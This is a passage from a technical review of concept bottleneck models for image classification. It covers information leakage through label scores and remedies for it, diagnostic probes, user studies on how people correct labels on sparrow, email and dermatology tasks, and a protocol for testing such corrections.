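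Another language model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, graded the explanations from 1 to 5. If–then rules scored highest for naming features that distinguish the chosen class from the others (3.9), ahead of feature lists (3.6) and description logic (3.1). Explanations that scored higher on this measure more often accompanied correct answers. A moderately structured format therefore seems best for these models, because it brings out useful features without requiring a formal language that they handle poorly.

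A model that writes a list of features can still use the whole image to choose the class, so the list is not a bottleneck. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues saw models name a flower correctly while giving the wrong number of petals. Correcting the petal count might not change the answer, because the model may never have used the count.

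## Training the classifier so that its decision depends on the labels

A concept bottleneck model has to base its decision on its label scores, unlike a multimodal model that writes out a list of features. But a score can contain information beyond whether its label applies to the image.

Suppose two bird species both have red wings, and no label on the list tells them apart. During joint training, the detector learns to output 0.62 for "red wing" when it sees species A and 0.58 when it sees species B. The class predictor needs only one large weight to use the difference:

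score A − score B = 100 × (red wing − 0.60)

This gives a difference of 2 for the first bird and −2 for the second, which correspond to probabilities of 88% and 12% for species A. A person sees a red-wing score of about 0.6 for both birds and can't tell why the answers differ. If they confirm the red wing by setting the score to 1, the difference rises to 40 and the model classifies both birds as A.

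The label loss does little to prevent this. With the usual loss, −log p, a score of 0.62 gives a loss of 0.48 and a score of 0.58 gives 0.54. Meanwhile, the code lowers the class loss from 0.69, the loss when each of two classes is given a probability of 0.5, to 0.13. The detector could also use scores of 0.99 and 0.97, which would make the label look almost perfect.

This happens in real models. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trained models to name the shape of the object in Shapes3D pictures, using labels for other properties, such as its colour. An ordinary bottleneck model got every label and every shape right. A model that passed only yes/no answers to the class predictor also got every label right, but only 29.7% of the shapes, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four. The ordinary model's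 graded scores must therefore have carried information about the shape.

### Inside the scores or around them

Leakage can take two routes, which need different repairs. The "red wing" code travels inside a score. Espinosa Zarlenga defines this kind as a score containing more information about the class than the true label does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here Cᵢ is the true label, Ĉᵢ is its score and Y is the class. If the two red-winged species are equally common, the true label gives 0 bits of information about which one is in the picture, and the coded score gives 1 bit. A score can also leak information about another label, for example if the "red wing" score is slightly higher for birds with long bills.

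Information from the image can also reach the class predictor without passing through the scores. Some models give the predictor extra numbers, computed from the image, that have no label attached. These numbers could determine the class even if every score contained only information about its own label.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) presents an information-theoretic framework for measuring leakage. Such measures can miss the second route, in which a model predicts the class from the image instead of from its labels. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed how much class information the label scores contain beyond what is in the true labels, and found 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model had the lowest value, but it takes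 the second route, so its label scores have little to do with its decision.

Neither definition covers a detector that uses the wrong part of the image. If a model bases its "red wing" score on the bird's head, as patch-based models often did, the score may contain no hidden information and still mislead anyone who checks the wing.

### What each design gains and risks

The three training methods differ in how easily the detector's scores can come to carry information about the class beyond the labels themselves. In joint training, the class loss changes the detector, so the detector can learn to encode this information while the class predictor learns to use it. Sequential training keeps the class loss away from the detector, but the class predictor can still use any information in the graded scores. That information was enough to identify the species of 72% of CUB's birds when the detector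 could use the whole image. Independent training prevents this too, because the class predictor learns from the true labels, and nothing in its training teaches it to treat 0.62 and 0.58 as different species.

Rounding the scores to yes or no removes small differences, such as 0.62 versus 0.58, but also removes real uncertainty, so a half-hidden wing counts as either fully red or not red at all. Yes/no labels can also still leak information about the class through their combinations. Three meaningless labels have eight combinations, enough to identify eight classes. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, cite an earlier finding that adding meaningless yes/no labels can raise accuracy. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), yes/no labels leak less than graded ones.

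Concept embedding models go in the opposite direction and give each label a vector, typically of 16 numbers. For every label, the network computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and blends them according to the label's probability p:

v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

If each vector has two numbers, with v⁺ = (2, 1), v⁻ = (0, 3) and p = 0.9, the class predictor receives (1.8, 1.2). For another bird with the same p and v⁻ but v⁺ = (2, −1), it receives (1.8, −0.6). The screen shows "red wing: 0.9" for both birds, but the class predictor can use the second number to tell their species apart. With 112 labels, a person sees 112 numbers, while the class predictor receives 1,792, or 16 per label.

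A correction replaces the blend with v⁺ or v⁻. The extra information the model relies on survives, because the two v⁺ vectors still differ. Developers usually also correct labels at random during training so that the class predictor learns to respond to corrections. In his experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga corrected each label with a probability of 25%.

| Design | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | Corrections supply the kind of values the class predictor learned from | Low accuracy if labels are missing, and no adjustment for the detector's mistakes |
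| Sequential training | The class predictor adapts to the detector's usual errors | It can also use stray information in graded scores |
| Joint training | Often the highest accuracy of the three | The detector learns to encode the class |
| Yes/no scores | Small differences can't carry a code | Loss of doubt and degree, and combinations of labels can still leak |
| One vector per label | High accuracy that can survive corrections | Most of what the class predictor uses is invisible |

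### How much of the accuracy the visible scores explain

Saralajew and colleagues measured leakage around the scores by trying to reproduce each model's accuracy. They froze the trained model and fitted a new linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from the model's label scores alone. They repeated this with the scores rounded to yes or no and, for the embedding model, with its vectors.

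| Model and labels | Model's own accuracy | Rebuilt from scores | Rebuilt from rounded scores | Rebuilt from vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Embedding model, image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Joint bottleneck, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Joint bottleneck, image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

With image-level labels, a probe that receives only the embedding model's visible scores is 15 points less accurate than the model itself. The same kind of probe matches the model's accuracy when it receives the vectors, so the gap comes from information in the numbers that a person doesn't see, not from a weak probe.

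The joint bottleneck model has much smaller gaps of 1.0 and 3.6 points. Its class predictor receives only the scores, so these gaps probably arise because the predictor was trained together with the detector, while the probe was trained later. They give a rough idea of how large a gap the method can produce when no information bypasses the scores.

A small gap does not rule out leakage in the scores. The joint model's rounded scores still give 52.1% accuracy in identifying the birds, compared with only 37.5% for the true image-level labels. Some of the difference may be legitimate, but the detector's mistakes may also correlate with species and so help identify the bird.

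Rounding is uninformative with class-level labels because a detector can infer them all from the species. It lowers the embedding model's score by only 0.1 points with these labels, compared with 13.5 points with image-level labels.

For each picture, Saralajew and colleagues also rounded the embedding model's scores for the visible labels and found the species whose row of class-level labels differed from them in the fewest places. This species matched the model's answer only 79.5% of the time, so for about a fifth of the pictures, a person who looked up the displayed labels would arrive at a different bird than the model did.

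The overall strength of the label scores can also carry class information. A standard score is the length of the image's feature vector times the length of the label's vector times the cosine of the angle between them. In one bottleneck model, longer feature vectors pushed many labels to extreme values at once. When Saralajew and colleagues set all the lengths to 1, label accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. Losing the strength information may not explain the whole drop, because the narrower range of scores may also have made the class predictor harder to train.

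### What joint training does to the labels

The probes show where the information is, but the two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the class loss. To isolate it, Saralajew and colleagues trained the patch-based detector with 33-pixel patches with and without a class loss, using class-level labels. In both cases, they froze the scores and fitted a probe.

| Training | Species named from scores | Label accuracy | Present label ranked above absent one |
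|---|---|---|---|
| Label loss only | 43% | 90% | 83% |
| Label loss and class loss | 55% | 71% | 72% |

The scores became more useful for identifying birds but less accurate as descriptions of them. Their accuracy of 71% is lower than the roughly 80% a detector would get by always answering "absent". Rounding the scores would not have fixed this, since the rounded scores could also be used to identify 55% of the species.

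Using small patches therefore doesn't prevent the class loss from reducing label accuracy. A larger weight on the label loss might have kept accuracy higher, and results varied by several points between runs. Even so, anyone who uses joint training should compare its label accuracy with that of a detector trained on the labels alone.

### Penalising whatever else a score contains

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to a gap in the objective. The label loss requires each score to contain its label, but nothing in the objective prevents the score from containing other information too. In the worst case, one score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the label loss.

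Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a term that predicts the score from the true label and penalises whatever this prediction misses. In general, the term is a distance between two probability distributions, but with the settings they use it reduces to a squared difference. Up to constant factors, training minimises

class loss + β × (sum of label losses) + γ × (sum of ½(sⱼ − tⱼ)²)

Here sⱼ is the score of label j, and tⱼ is its target, which is 3 if the label is present and −3 if it is absent. The numbers β and γ set the weight of each term.

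Suppose two red-winged birds have scores of 3.4 and 2.6. Both lie on the correct side, so the label loss is almost satisfied. The new term adds a penalty of ½ × 0.4² = 0.08 for each score and pulls both towards 3, where the scores would no longer distinguish the birds. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, which would make a difference of 0.8 hard to detect even without the new term. Corrections also become simpler, because setting a label to "present" means setting its score to 3, a typical value that the class predictor was trained on.

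To measure what remained, Almudévar and colleagues hid some properties from the label list. They then trained one classifier to guess a hidden property from the true labels and another to guess it from the labels plus the scores. In each cell below, the first figure is leakage, the share of uncertainty about the hidden properties that the scores removed, and the second is class accuracy.

| Model | Shapes3D: leakage, accuracy | CIFAR-10: leakage, accuracy | CUB: leakage, accuracy |
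|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5%, 100% | 19.8%, 72.1% | 3.8%, 77.4% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 18.1%, 100% | 18.5%, 73.8% | 3.8%, 77.6% |
| Embedding model | 15.8%, 100% | 27.2%, 73.1% | 3.9%, 77.5% |
| Weak penalty | 2.5%, 100% | 18.0%, 72.4% | 3.4%, 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 0.2%, 32.2% | 18.1%, 70.8% | 2.8%, 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0%, 30.1% | 17.6%, 70.5% | 2.4%, 73.5% |

On the simple pictures of Shapes3D, a strong penalty removes the leakage, and class accuracy falls to about what the labels support. On photographs, the penalty reduces leakage only modestly, by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by not much more than the variation between runs on CUB. Label accuracy on CUB falls only slightly with the strong penalty, from 96.3% to 95.8%.

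With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, the model still identifies every shape from labels that don't describe shape, even though measured leakage is only 2.5%. The measure missed this because the only hidden properties it tested were the colours of the wall and floor. Class accuracy far above labels-only accuracy was the better sign of leakage.

Corrections worked best with a weak or medium penalty, especially when a person corrected only some of the labels. In ordinary bottleneck models, correcting many labels sometimes increased the error. On the animal photographs of AwA2, where little information leaked to begin with, corrections worked about equally well in all the models.

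The penalty also can't make a detector base its output on the right part. A detector that predicts "red wing" from the head can output exactly 3 each time and satisfy all three terms.

### Two-level labels with fixed weights

Another remedy restricts the class predictor. For every class, Sun and colleagues ask GPT-4 for five visible parts, such as "tail", and then for six descriptions of each part's shape, colour or size, such as "fan tail". A fixed table of zeros and ones records which descriptions belong to which class. The class score is the sum of the scores of its descriptions, so no class weights need training.

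Suppose that goldfish and betta fish share the label "orange body", that only goldfish have "fan tail" and that only bettas have "veil tail". If the labels score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the goldfish's total is 1.7 and the betta's is 1.0. The shared label adds the same amount to both totals, so a code hidden in "orange body" can't affect the choice between them. A difference of 0.04 in "fan tail" changes the goldfish's total by 0.04, because no large weight can magnify it. Every class needs a label of its own, because a class whose labels all belong to another class can never score higher than that class.

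On CUB, the method reached 86.0% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for LaBo and 86.4% for a classifier that used the image features directly.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the fixed table eliminates leakage through graded scores. The table constrains the class predictor, but the class loss still trains the detector. Their annotation step also marks each training image only with descriptions from its own class. It can mark a goldfish "fan tail", but it can't mark another fish that has a fan tail unless that fish's class also lists the description. The detector can then learn "fan tail" as another name for goldfish, much like "bird pizza".

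Their test doesn't rule this out. They removed the most important labels first and recorded how quickly accuracy fell, assuming that a leaky model can stay accurate without them. With the top 10% removed, a model with random labels still classified about 90% of the flowers correctly, while their own model's accuracy fell fastest. But accuracy will also fall quickly in any model that relies on few labels per class, whether or not it detects them properly.

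A tree of labels has a similar limit. When Wang and Paschke gave each of their tree's four branch points as many random words as the flat model had in total, the tree lost its resistance to them, and its accuracy was about the same as the flat model's.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real label lists are usually incomplete and few people will use an inaccurate model. The class predictor therefore needs some information that the labels don't contain, and the practical problem is keeping that information from interfering with the labels.

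He calls leakage benign if the extra part of the representation supplies information the labels lack, and each label's own contribution stays in the component that a correction changes. In the earlier example of the two prohibition signs, if there is no label for the white bar, an unnamed number could encode whether the bar is present. If the detector then mistakes the round sign for a triangle, a person can correct the shape, and the unnamed number still separates "no entry" from "prohibited for all vehicles".

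To encourage this arrangement, he adds one term to the joint loss:

λᵢₙₜ × (class loss after setting every label to its true value)

Training includes corrections to the model's predicted labels, so the model learns to take label information from the labels and everything else from the extra numbers. As λᵢₙₜ, the weight on the correction term, grows without limit, this becomes independent training. For an embedding model, adding the term lengthened training by only about 10%.

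His main example is the CUB model with 22 labels, which scores 26 points higher than independent training because of its 500 unnamed numbers. Correcting this model's labels raised its accuracy when it was trained with the new term, but helped little otherwise. The detector trained with the term was about as good as the independent one. He also compared the five largest weights for each species. With the term, an average of 4.3 of the five matched those of the independent model, compared with 2.0 without it. Two independent models shared 4.5 on average.

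This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, but weaker evidence that people can understand the decision. The five largest weights don't show how much the other inputs contribute together. If 500 unnamed numbers each have a value of 1 and a weight of 0.1, they add 50 to a class score, while five labels that each have a value of 1 and a weight of 2 add only 10. The unnamed numbers must matter a great deal, given how much they raise accuracy.

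Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that a strict model can't fully explain its predictions either when labels are missing. The second point is doubtful, because a strict model's scores explain its answer even if it gets "no entry" wrong, and a person can see that the list has no label for the bar. The leaky model gets the sign right, but nothing visible explains why it chose that sign over the other prohibition sign.

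*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in how leading models respond to corrections on images unlike the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can severely reduce the benefit of corrections on such images. The unnamed numbers may be wrong, and nobody can correct them. He rightly regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks, but many people choose visible labels specifically to catch shortcuts.

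His experiments also show that the new term isn't enough by itself. On a set of 717 kinds of scene with about 20 images each, he had to switch off 75% of the unnamed numbers at random during training to stop them from memorising the pictures. On the animals of AwA2, with only nine labels, models that stored the extra information in the scores lost accuracy as corrections overwrote it.

Some leakage is therefore reasonable when accuracy matters most and people mainly need to correct mistakes. The leaked information should go through a separate channel, and the screen should show how much that channel added to the class score. Almudévar and colleagues propose a similar extra variable as future work, so that the named scores can stay free of leakage. If each decision must be justified, for example to a patient, a strict model with more labels is the better choice.

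### Finding the cause of a problem

Low accuracy, implausible labels and useless corrections can have several causes. Six measurements on the same test images help distinguish these causes. The figures below are invented to show typical patterns. Balanced label accuracy is the average of the accuracy on present labels and the accuracy on absent labels, so a detector that always predicts "absent" scores 50%.

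| Measurement | Missing labels | Badly detected labels | Leakage inside scores | Leakage around scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels-only accuracy | 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Balanced label accuracy | 92% | 65% | 92% | 92% |
| Model's own accuracy | 49% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Rebuilt from scores | 49% | 60% | 79% | 52% |
| Rebuilt from rounded scores | 48% | 57% | 53% | 49% |
| Model's accuracy with every label corrected | 50% | 88% | 35% | 80% |

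All six need image-level labels, because class-level labels inflate both labels-only accuracy and label accuracy. A few hundred individually annotated test images are enough for a first look at the detector and the corrections, but measuring labels-only accuracy also requires enough images of each class to train on.

If the current labels can't separate some classes, the remedy is to add labels that do. If nobody can name the difference between those classes, a separate unnamed channel is an option.

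When the labels are sufficient but badly detected, correcting them raises accuracy sharply. More annotations, larger images or marked regions may improve detection. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* identifies two problems that can make a detector inaccurate even without leakage. First, the images used to teach the labels may differ from those in the task. Developers can check this by training a small classifier to tell the two collections apart. If it succeeds easily, they should collect label examples from the task's images. Second, software that supplies the labels may make consistent mistakes, such as always marking "sky" and "clouds" together. Annotating more images with the same software won't fix these mistakes, so people need to check some of the annotations.

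When the scores themselves leak class information, accuracy is well above the labels-only figure with the graded scores but drops when someone rounds or corrects them. The first fix to try is training the detector without the class loss, using sequential or independent training. If the graded scores still encode extra class information, yes/no scores or the penalty of Almudévar and colleagues may reduce it. When the information bypasses the scores, the probe can't match the model's accuracy. The developer can then remove the vectors or unnamed numbers that carry it, or keep them and report their contribution.

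Two retraining tests can confirm a suspicion of leakage. Park shuffled the label rows among the training images, so that the labels carried no information about the picture or the class. The accuracy of a model with yes/no labels fell to chance or close to it. A label-free model stayed almost as accurate as before, so it could classify without meaningful labels. Tapli and colleagues replaced the label names with random letter strings or Roman law terms and still got over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. In the models they criticise, the detector and the class predictor are both linear, so together they are a single linear classifier. Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear layer to the detector so that the choice of labels affects accuracy.

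A model can have several faults at once. In the joint bottleneck model that Saralajew and colleagues trained on image-level labels, accuracy was 37.5% using the true labels, 58.2% for the model itself, and 52.1% using its rounded scores. The detector ranked a present label above an absent one only 64% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. This model probably has insufficient labels, poor detection and leakage in its scores. Removing the leakage first would lower accuracy and leave the labels unreliable, so it makes more sense to improve the label list and the annotations, retrain the detector on the labels alone, and then measure the remaining leakage.

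## Testing whether people can follow and correct the decisions

Most of the corrections described so far came from a dataset's annotations. A real user has to spot the wrong label in the picture, change it and judge whether the new answer is better. A user test should therefore answer four questions:

1. Can people check the labels? They see a picture and a definition, without the model's output, and decide whether the property is present.
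2. Can people predict the model's answer from its label scores?
3. Do people notice when the model is wrong, without also rejecting its correct answers?
4. Do people make better decisions with the model than without it?

Good results on one question don't guarantee good results on another. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 80% of the time will also be right 80% of the time. That may be better than they would do alone, but they will never catch the model's errors.

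### Two studies with 705 people

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses the last two questions. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person classified ten items and got no feedback. The model was right about eight of the ten.

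Each model used six labels, three pointing to each class. The email labels, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were partly a matter of opinion. The sparrow labels described visible features, such as "white throat" and "striped chest", and the researchers used only photographs that showed all the relevant body parts. Two of the researchers labeled the test items independently and agreed on 90% of the sparrow labels and 74% of the email labels.

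Participants were in one of four groups. The first group had no help, and the second saw only the model's answer. The third also saw six boxes, blue for labels the model had detected and grey for the others. The fourth could click the boxes to switch labels on or off and see whether the answer changed.

The table shows how often people chose the right class. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other averages and could be off by four or five points.

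| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and labels | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer, labels and corrections | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

On emails, all three kinds of support helped, but showing the labels was not clearly better overall than showing only the answer. On sparrows, only the two groups that saw labels did clearly better than the unaided group. Their lead of three or four points over the answer-only group could be due to chance. The best groups were only three points more accurate than the model alone.

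In the last column, people with any kind of support seem to have done worse on the model's mistakes than people with none, though none of these differences was statistically significant and each person saw only two such photographs. On emails, however, people who saw the model's labels were right 68% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. Unaided people did about as well as those who saw the labels, so the labels may only have undone the harm of showing a wrong answer.

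#### Who made corrections

People were more likely to switch wrongly detected labels than correct ones. In the sparrow study, they switched 33% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%.

Accuracy was 88% on sparrow photographs where people changed at least one label and 79% on the others. For emails, accuracy was nearly the same with and without changes (82% and 83%). About a third of the people who could make corrections never did (30 of 86 in the sparrow study and 31 of 87 in the email study).

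When Bogani and colleagues left those 30 people out, the sparrow group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly above the answer-only group's 79%. This comparison isn't fair, because they removed the least active people from only one group, and those who remained may simply have been more careful. The researchers reply that the same exclusion didn't produce a comparable improvement on emails. It still had some effect there, raising the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of unaided people. For sparrows, the ratio rose from 1.98 to 2.69.

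The gap between 88% and 79% remains when the analysis includes only people who made corrections at some point, so differences between these people and those who never made any don't explain all of it. But people choose which photographs to make corrections on. They may make more corrections when they can see the bird's features clearly, and they might have been right about those photographs anyway.

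#### Why visibility may not explain the difference

The two studies differ in too many ways besides their labels to show that corrections work when labels are visible and fail when they are subjective. One used text and the other used pictures. People also knew more about emails than about sparrows and were more confident about them, giving the highest confidence rating to 25% of emails and 12% of sparrows. A confident person has less reason to consult the model. A fairer test would use the same pictures and classes for everyone, and give one group visible labels and another group subjective ones.

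The instructions also varied within each study. In the sparrow study, everyone saw three example photographs of each species, but only the groups that would see labels also read a definition of each label, with a picture of the body part and the species the label indicated. Some of their advantage may come from these definitions and pictures, which would have helped even without a model.

The sparrow study excluded 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 from the unaided group and only 9 from the group that could make corrections. If those who passed were unusually careful, the unaided group's 73% is too high and the study understates the benefit of support.

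Even some of the sparrow labels were flawed. The researchers renamed some to make them easier to understand, and changed CUB's "brown crown" to "crested head". But a crest is a tuft of feathers, and the detector had been trained on annotations of colour. A participant who saw a brown crown without a crest would switch the label off, giving the class predictor the wrong value for crown colour.

#### Effects on trust

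Overall trust in the model did not differ clearly between the three supported groups in either study. People who made corrections agreed less strongly than the answer-only group that the system could outperform a novice. Their median rating on a seven-point scale was 4 instead of 5 for sparrows, and 3.5 instead of 4 for emails. The system did outperform novices, getting 80% of its answers right compared with 73% and 76% for unaided people. Seeing its wrong labels may have made people underrate it.

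Each additional wrong label also seemed to make people less likely to accept a correct answer if they could see the sparrow labels but not change them. People who could correct the labels showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was only just significant, and no photograph had more than two wrong labels, so the finding needs another test.

### Which label to check first

If people will check only one or two labels, the program should suggest the ones most worth their time. The best candidate is a label that the detector is unsure about, that has a large effect on the answer and that a person can check quickly. *Measuring What Matters* combines these in one rule:

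priority = q(1 − q) × |P₁ − P₀| / cost

Here q is the detector's probability that the label is present. P₁ is the probability of the final class if the label is set to "present", and P₀ is its probability if the label is set to "absent". The factor q(1 − q) is largest when q is 0.5 and falls to zero as the detector becomes certain.

Suppose a model distinguishes the two sparrows using three labels, with these invented weights:

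P(Savannah) = 0.35 + 0.10 × white throat + 0.55 × striped chest − 0.35 × plain sides

For one photograph, the detector gives the labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, so P(Savannah) is 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.495 − 0.245 = 0.65. Checking the sides takes longer because the user has to zoom in.

| | White throat | Striped chest | Plain sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, q(1 − q) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
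| Effect on the answer | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty × effect | 0.0250 | 0.0495 | 0.0735 |
| Seconds to check | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Priority | 0.0125 | 0.0248 | 0.0123 |

Ranking by uncertainty alone would put the throat first. Adding the effect would put the sides first, and adding the cost as well would put the chest first.

If the person sees no stripes on the chest, P(Savannah) falls to 0.155 and the answer changes to Le Conte's. If the chest is striped, P(Savannah) rises to 0.705 and can't then fall below 0.55 whatever the throat and sides look like, so the person doesn't need to check them.

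For decision support, the benchmark instead picks the label or group of labels whose check is most likely to change the answer, and asks for help only if that chance is above 20%. If the person may check only one label in this example, the program doesn't ask, because only the absence of stripes would change the answer and the detector gives that a probability of 10%. If the person may check two, the program asks about the throat and the sides. Finding that the throat isn't white and the sides are plain would change the answer by lowering P(Savannah) to 0.495, and the detector's probabilities put the chance of that at 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

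Both rules rely on the detector's own probabilities. If the detector gives a probability of 0.99 to a stripe that isn't there, neither rule is likely to select that label for a person to check. A few random checks are therefore sensible, because they can reveal these confident errors.

Leaving the choice entirely to users is not a good alternative. In the test by Barker and colleagues, people chose properties that were of little use to the model. Different people's choices for the same photograph also differed by an average of 9.6 of the 28 attribute groups.

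#### When the person makes mistakes

The rules also assume that the person judges the label correctly. *Measuring What Matters* tests this on drawings of two types of robot, with simulated users. Without corrections, a bottleneck model classified 84.5% of the robots correctly. A perfect user who corrected at most one label per robot raised this to 91.8%. A user who judged each label correctly 80% of the time raised it to 88.6% when checking one label, but only to 86.0% when checking all of them, because the additional checks introduced more mistakes than they fixed.

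Average accuracy isn't enough to predict how useful a person's corrections will be. A language model and the simulated person each judged about 80% of the labels correctly, but the language model's corrections produced only 11% of the improvement that a perfect user's would, compared with 42% for the simulated person's. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the label that most often needed correcting.

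One simple adjustment, not part of the benchmark, is to multiply a label's priority by 2r − 1, where r is the share of images on which people judge that label correctly. This factor is 1 if people are always right and 0 if they are right half the time, as they would be by guessing.

### Work saved after paying for the checks

Checking labels takes time, so higher accuracy may not mean less work. *Measuring What Matters* measures the balance for tasks where the model handles easy cases and passes the rest to a person:

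work saved = share of cases the model settles − average share of labels a person checks per case

Suppose a model with 27 labels settles 80 of 100 cases alone. A person then checks three labels on each of the other 20, which lets the model settle seven more. The person has checked 60 of the 2,700 labels, or about 2.2%. Subtracting this from the 87% of cases settled gives 84.8% of the work saved.

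The test images show Sudoku boards with handwritten digits. Each of the 27 labels records whether one row, column or block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The target is 99% accuracy on the boards the model classifies. The table shows the work saved by an ordinary bottleneck model when all checks take equal effort and when checking a block takes twice as much effort as checking a row or column. In the last column, the person continues checking labels until the model classifies the board or no remaining label can change the model's predicted probability.

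| Image and cost | No checks | Up to 1 label | Up to 3 labels | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High resolution, equal costs | 79.8% | 81.0% | 81.9% | 74.5% |
| High resolution, blocks cost double | 79.8% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Low resolution, equal costs | 58.8% | 63.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Low resolution, blocks cost double | 58.8% | 63.1% | 65.2% | 60.0% |

A few checks save about the same amount of work under either set of assumptions about the effort each check takes. Unlimited checking is less worthwhile when some checks take a lot of effort. A third set of assumptions, in which rows and columns take more effort to check than blocks, led to similar results. At high resolution, the gains from checking are smaller than the variation between runs. Checks help more at low resolution, where the detector makes more mistakes.

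With equal costs, the best limit was three checks per board at high resolution and eight at low resolution. Developers can find this limit before release. When the researchers chose it using a separate set of boards, the result was only about half a percentage point worse than with the best limit for the test boards.

More checks stop helping partly because the class predictor is imperfect. At high resolution, about 42% of the boards that the model had left unclassified stayed that way even with every label correct, because the predictor had low confidence on boards that broke only a few rules. A predictor that required all 27 labels to be true would classify them. If a model still can't classify images when their labels are correct, the developer should improve the class predictor before asking people for more checks.

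The simulated user never makes a mistake and spends no time reading the screen, so real savings would be smaller. A test with real people should measure effort as the time they spend on each label, including the time spent deciding that a label needs no change.

### Evidence from experts

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested a bottleneck model with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees who had experience in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 labels, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about 70% of these photographs. Everyone could change the label scores with sliders.

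Seven of the 12 experts changed labels. They made 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's answer. The researchers classified about half of the changes as attempts to correct an error and the rest as adjustments, for example to see how the model would react. The changes generally made the labels more accurate but did not clearly improve the model's answers. The experts who changed labels were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the others.

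The experts agreed with the model's original answer on 66% of the photographs where they changed a label and 82% of the others. Furby and colleagues interpret the lower figure as a sign of better-calibrated trust because it is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. However, matching the model's accuracy doesn't show that the experts accepted the correct answers. If a model is right about seven of ten photographs, a doctor who accepts seven of its answers could be accepting all seven correct ones, or all three wrong ones and only four correct ones. Experts may also have changed labels because they already doubted the answer, in which case the corrections didn't cause the disagreement.

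As Bogani and colleagues point out, the study had no comparison groups that worked unaided, saw only the model's answer, or saw labels they couldn't change. The experts were more accurate than the model, but they might have done just as well without it. With only 12 people, the study could detect only large effects. The half who also saw heat maps were right 82% of the time, compared with 75% for the other half, but this difference could be due to chance.

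The same researchers had 104 non-professionals play the card game Blackjack with advice from a model. Here, showing labels such as the total of the player's cards did help. People with the more accurate model chose the best move 91% of the time when they saw its labels and 85% when they saw only its advice. Letting them change the labels did not clearly help further.

Experts can evidently use such an interface. Clinicians who tried the ultrasound model found its properties easier to correct than its outlines. But none of these tests shows that corrections help experts make better decisions.

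### A test protocol

The first step, which needs no participants, is to replace the predicted labels with carefully checked ones and measure how much the model's accuracy changes. *Measuring What Matters* did this for seven labels on close-up skin images. When the labels came from clinicians, correcting all seven raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. When they came from CLIP, correcting all seven lowered accuracy slightly, from 69.7% to 68.8%, and correcting only two lowered it to 60.0%. If perfect corrections don't help, real users' corrections won't either, so the model needs to be fixed before users test it.

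Next, the developer prepares two sets of images. In the main set, every label is visible and at least two people have checked the annotations by hand. If labels could be hidden, a user might fail to confirm a striped chest only because the image shows the bird from behind. The second set is a random sample of the images expected in practice, which the developer uses to measure how often labels are hidden.

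The main set should include more model errors than the two per person in the sparrow study, with some from each class. The developer should report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers, then weight them by the model's real error rate. If the model is right 95% of the time in practice, unweighted results from a test in which it is wrong half the time will exaggerate the value of catching errors.

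#### Comparison groups

Five groups separate the effects that the sparrow study mixed together. Each group gets everything the previous one had, plus one addition:

| Group | Addition | What the comparison with the previous group measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The image alone | – |
| 2 | Label definitions, and which class each label points to | The value of a checklist without a model |
| 3 | The model's answer | The value of the answer |
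| 4 | The detected labels | The value of the explanation |
| 5 | The ability to correct labels | The value of corrections |

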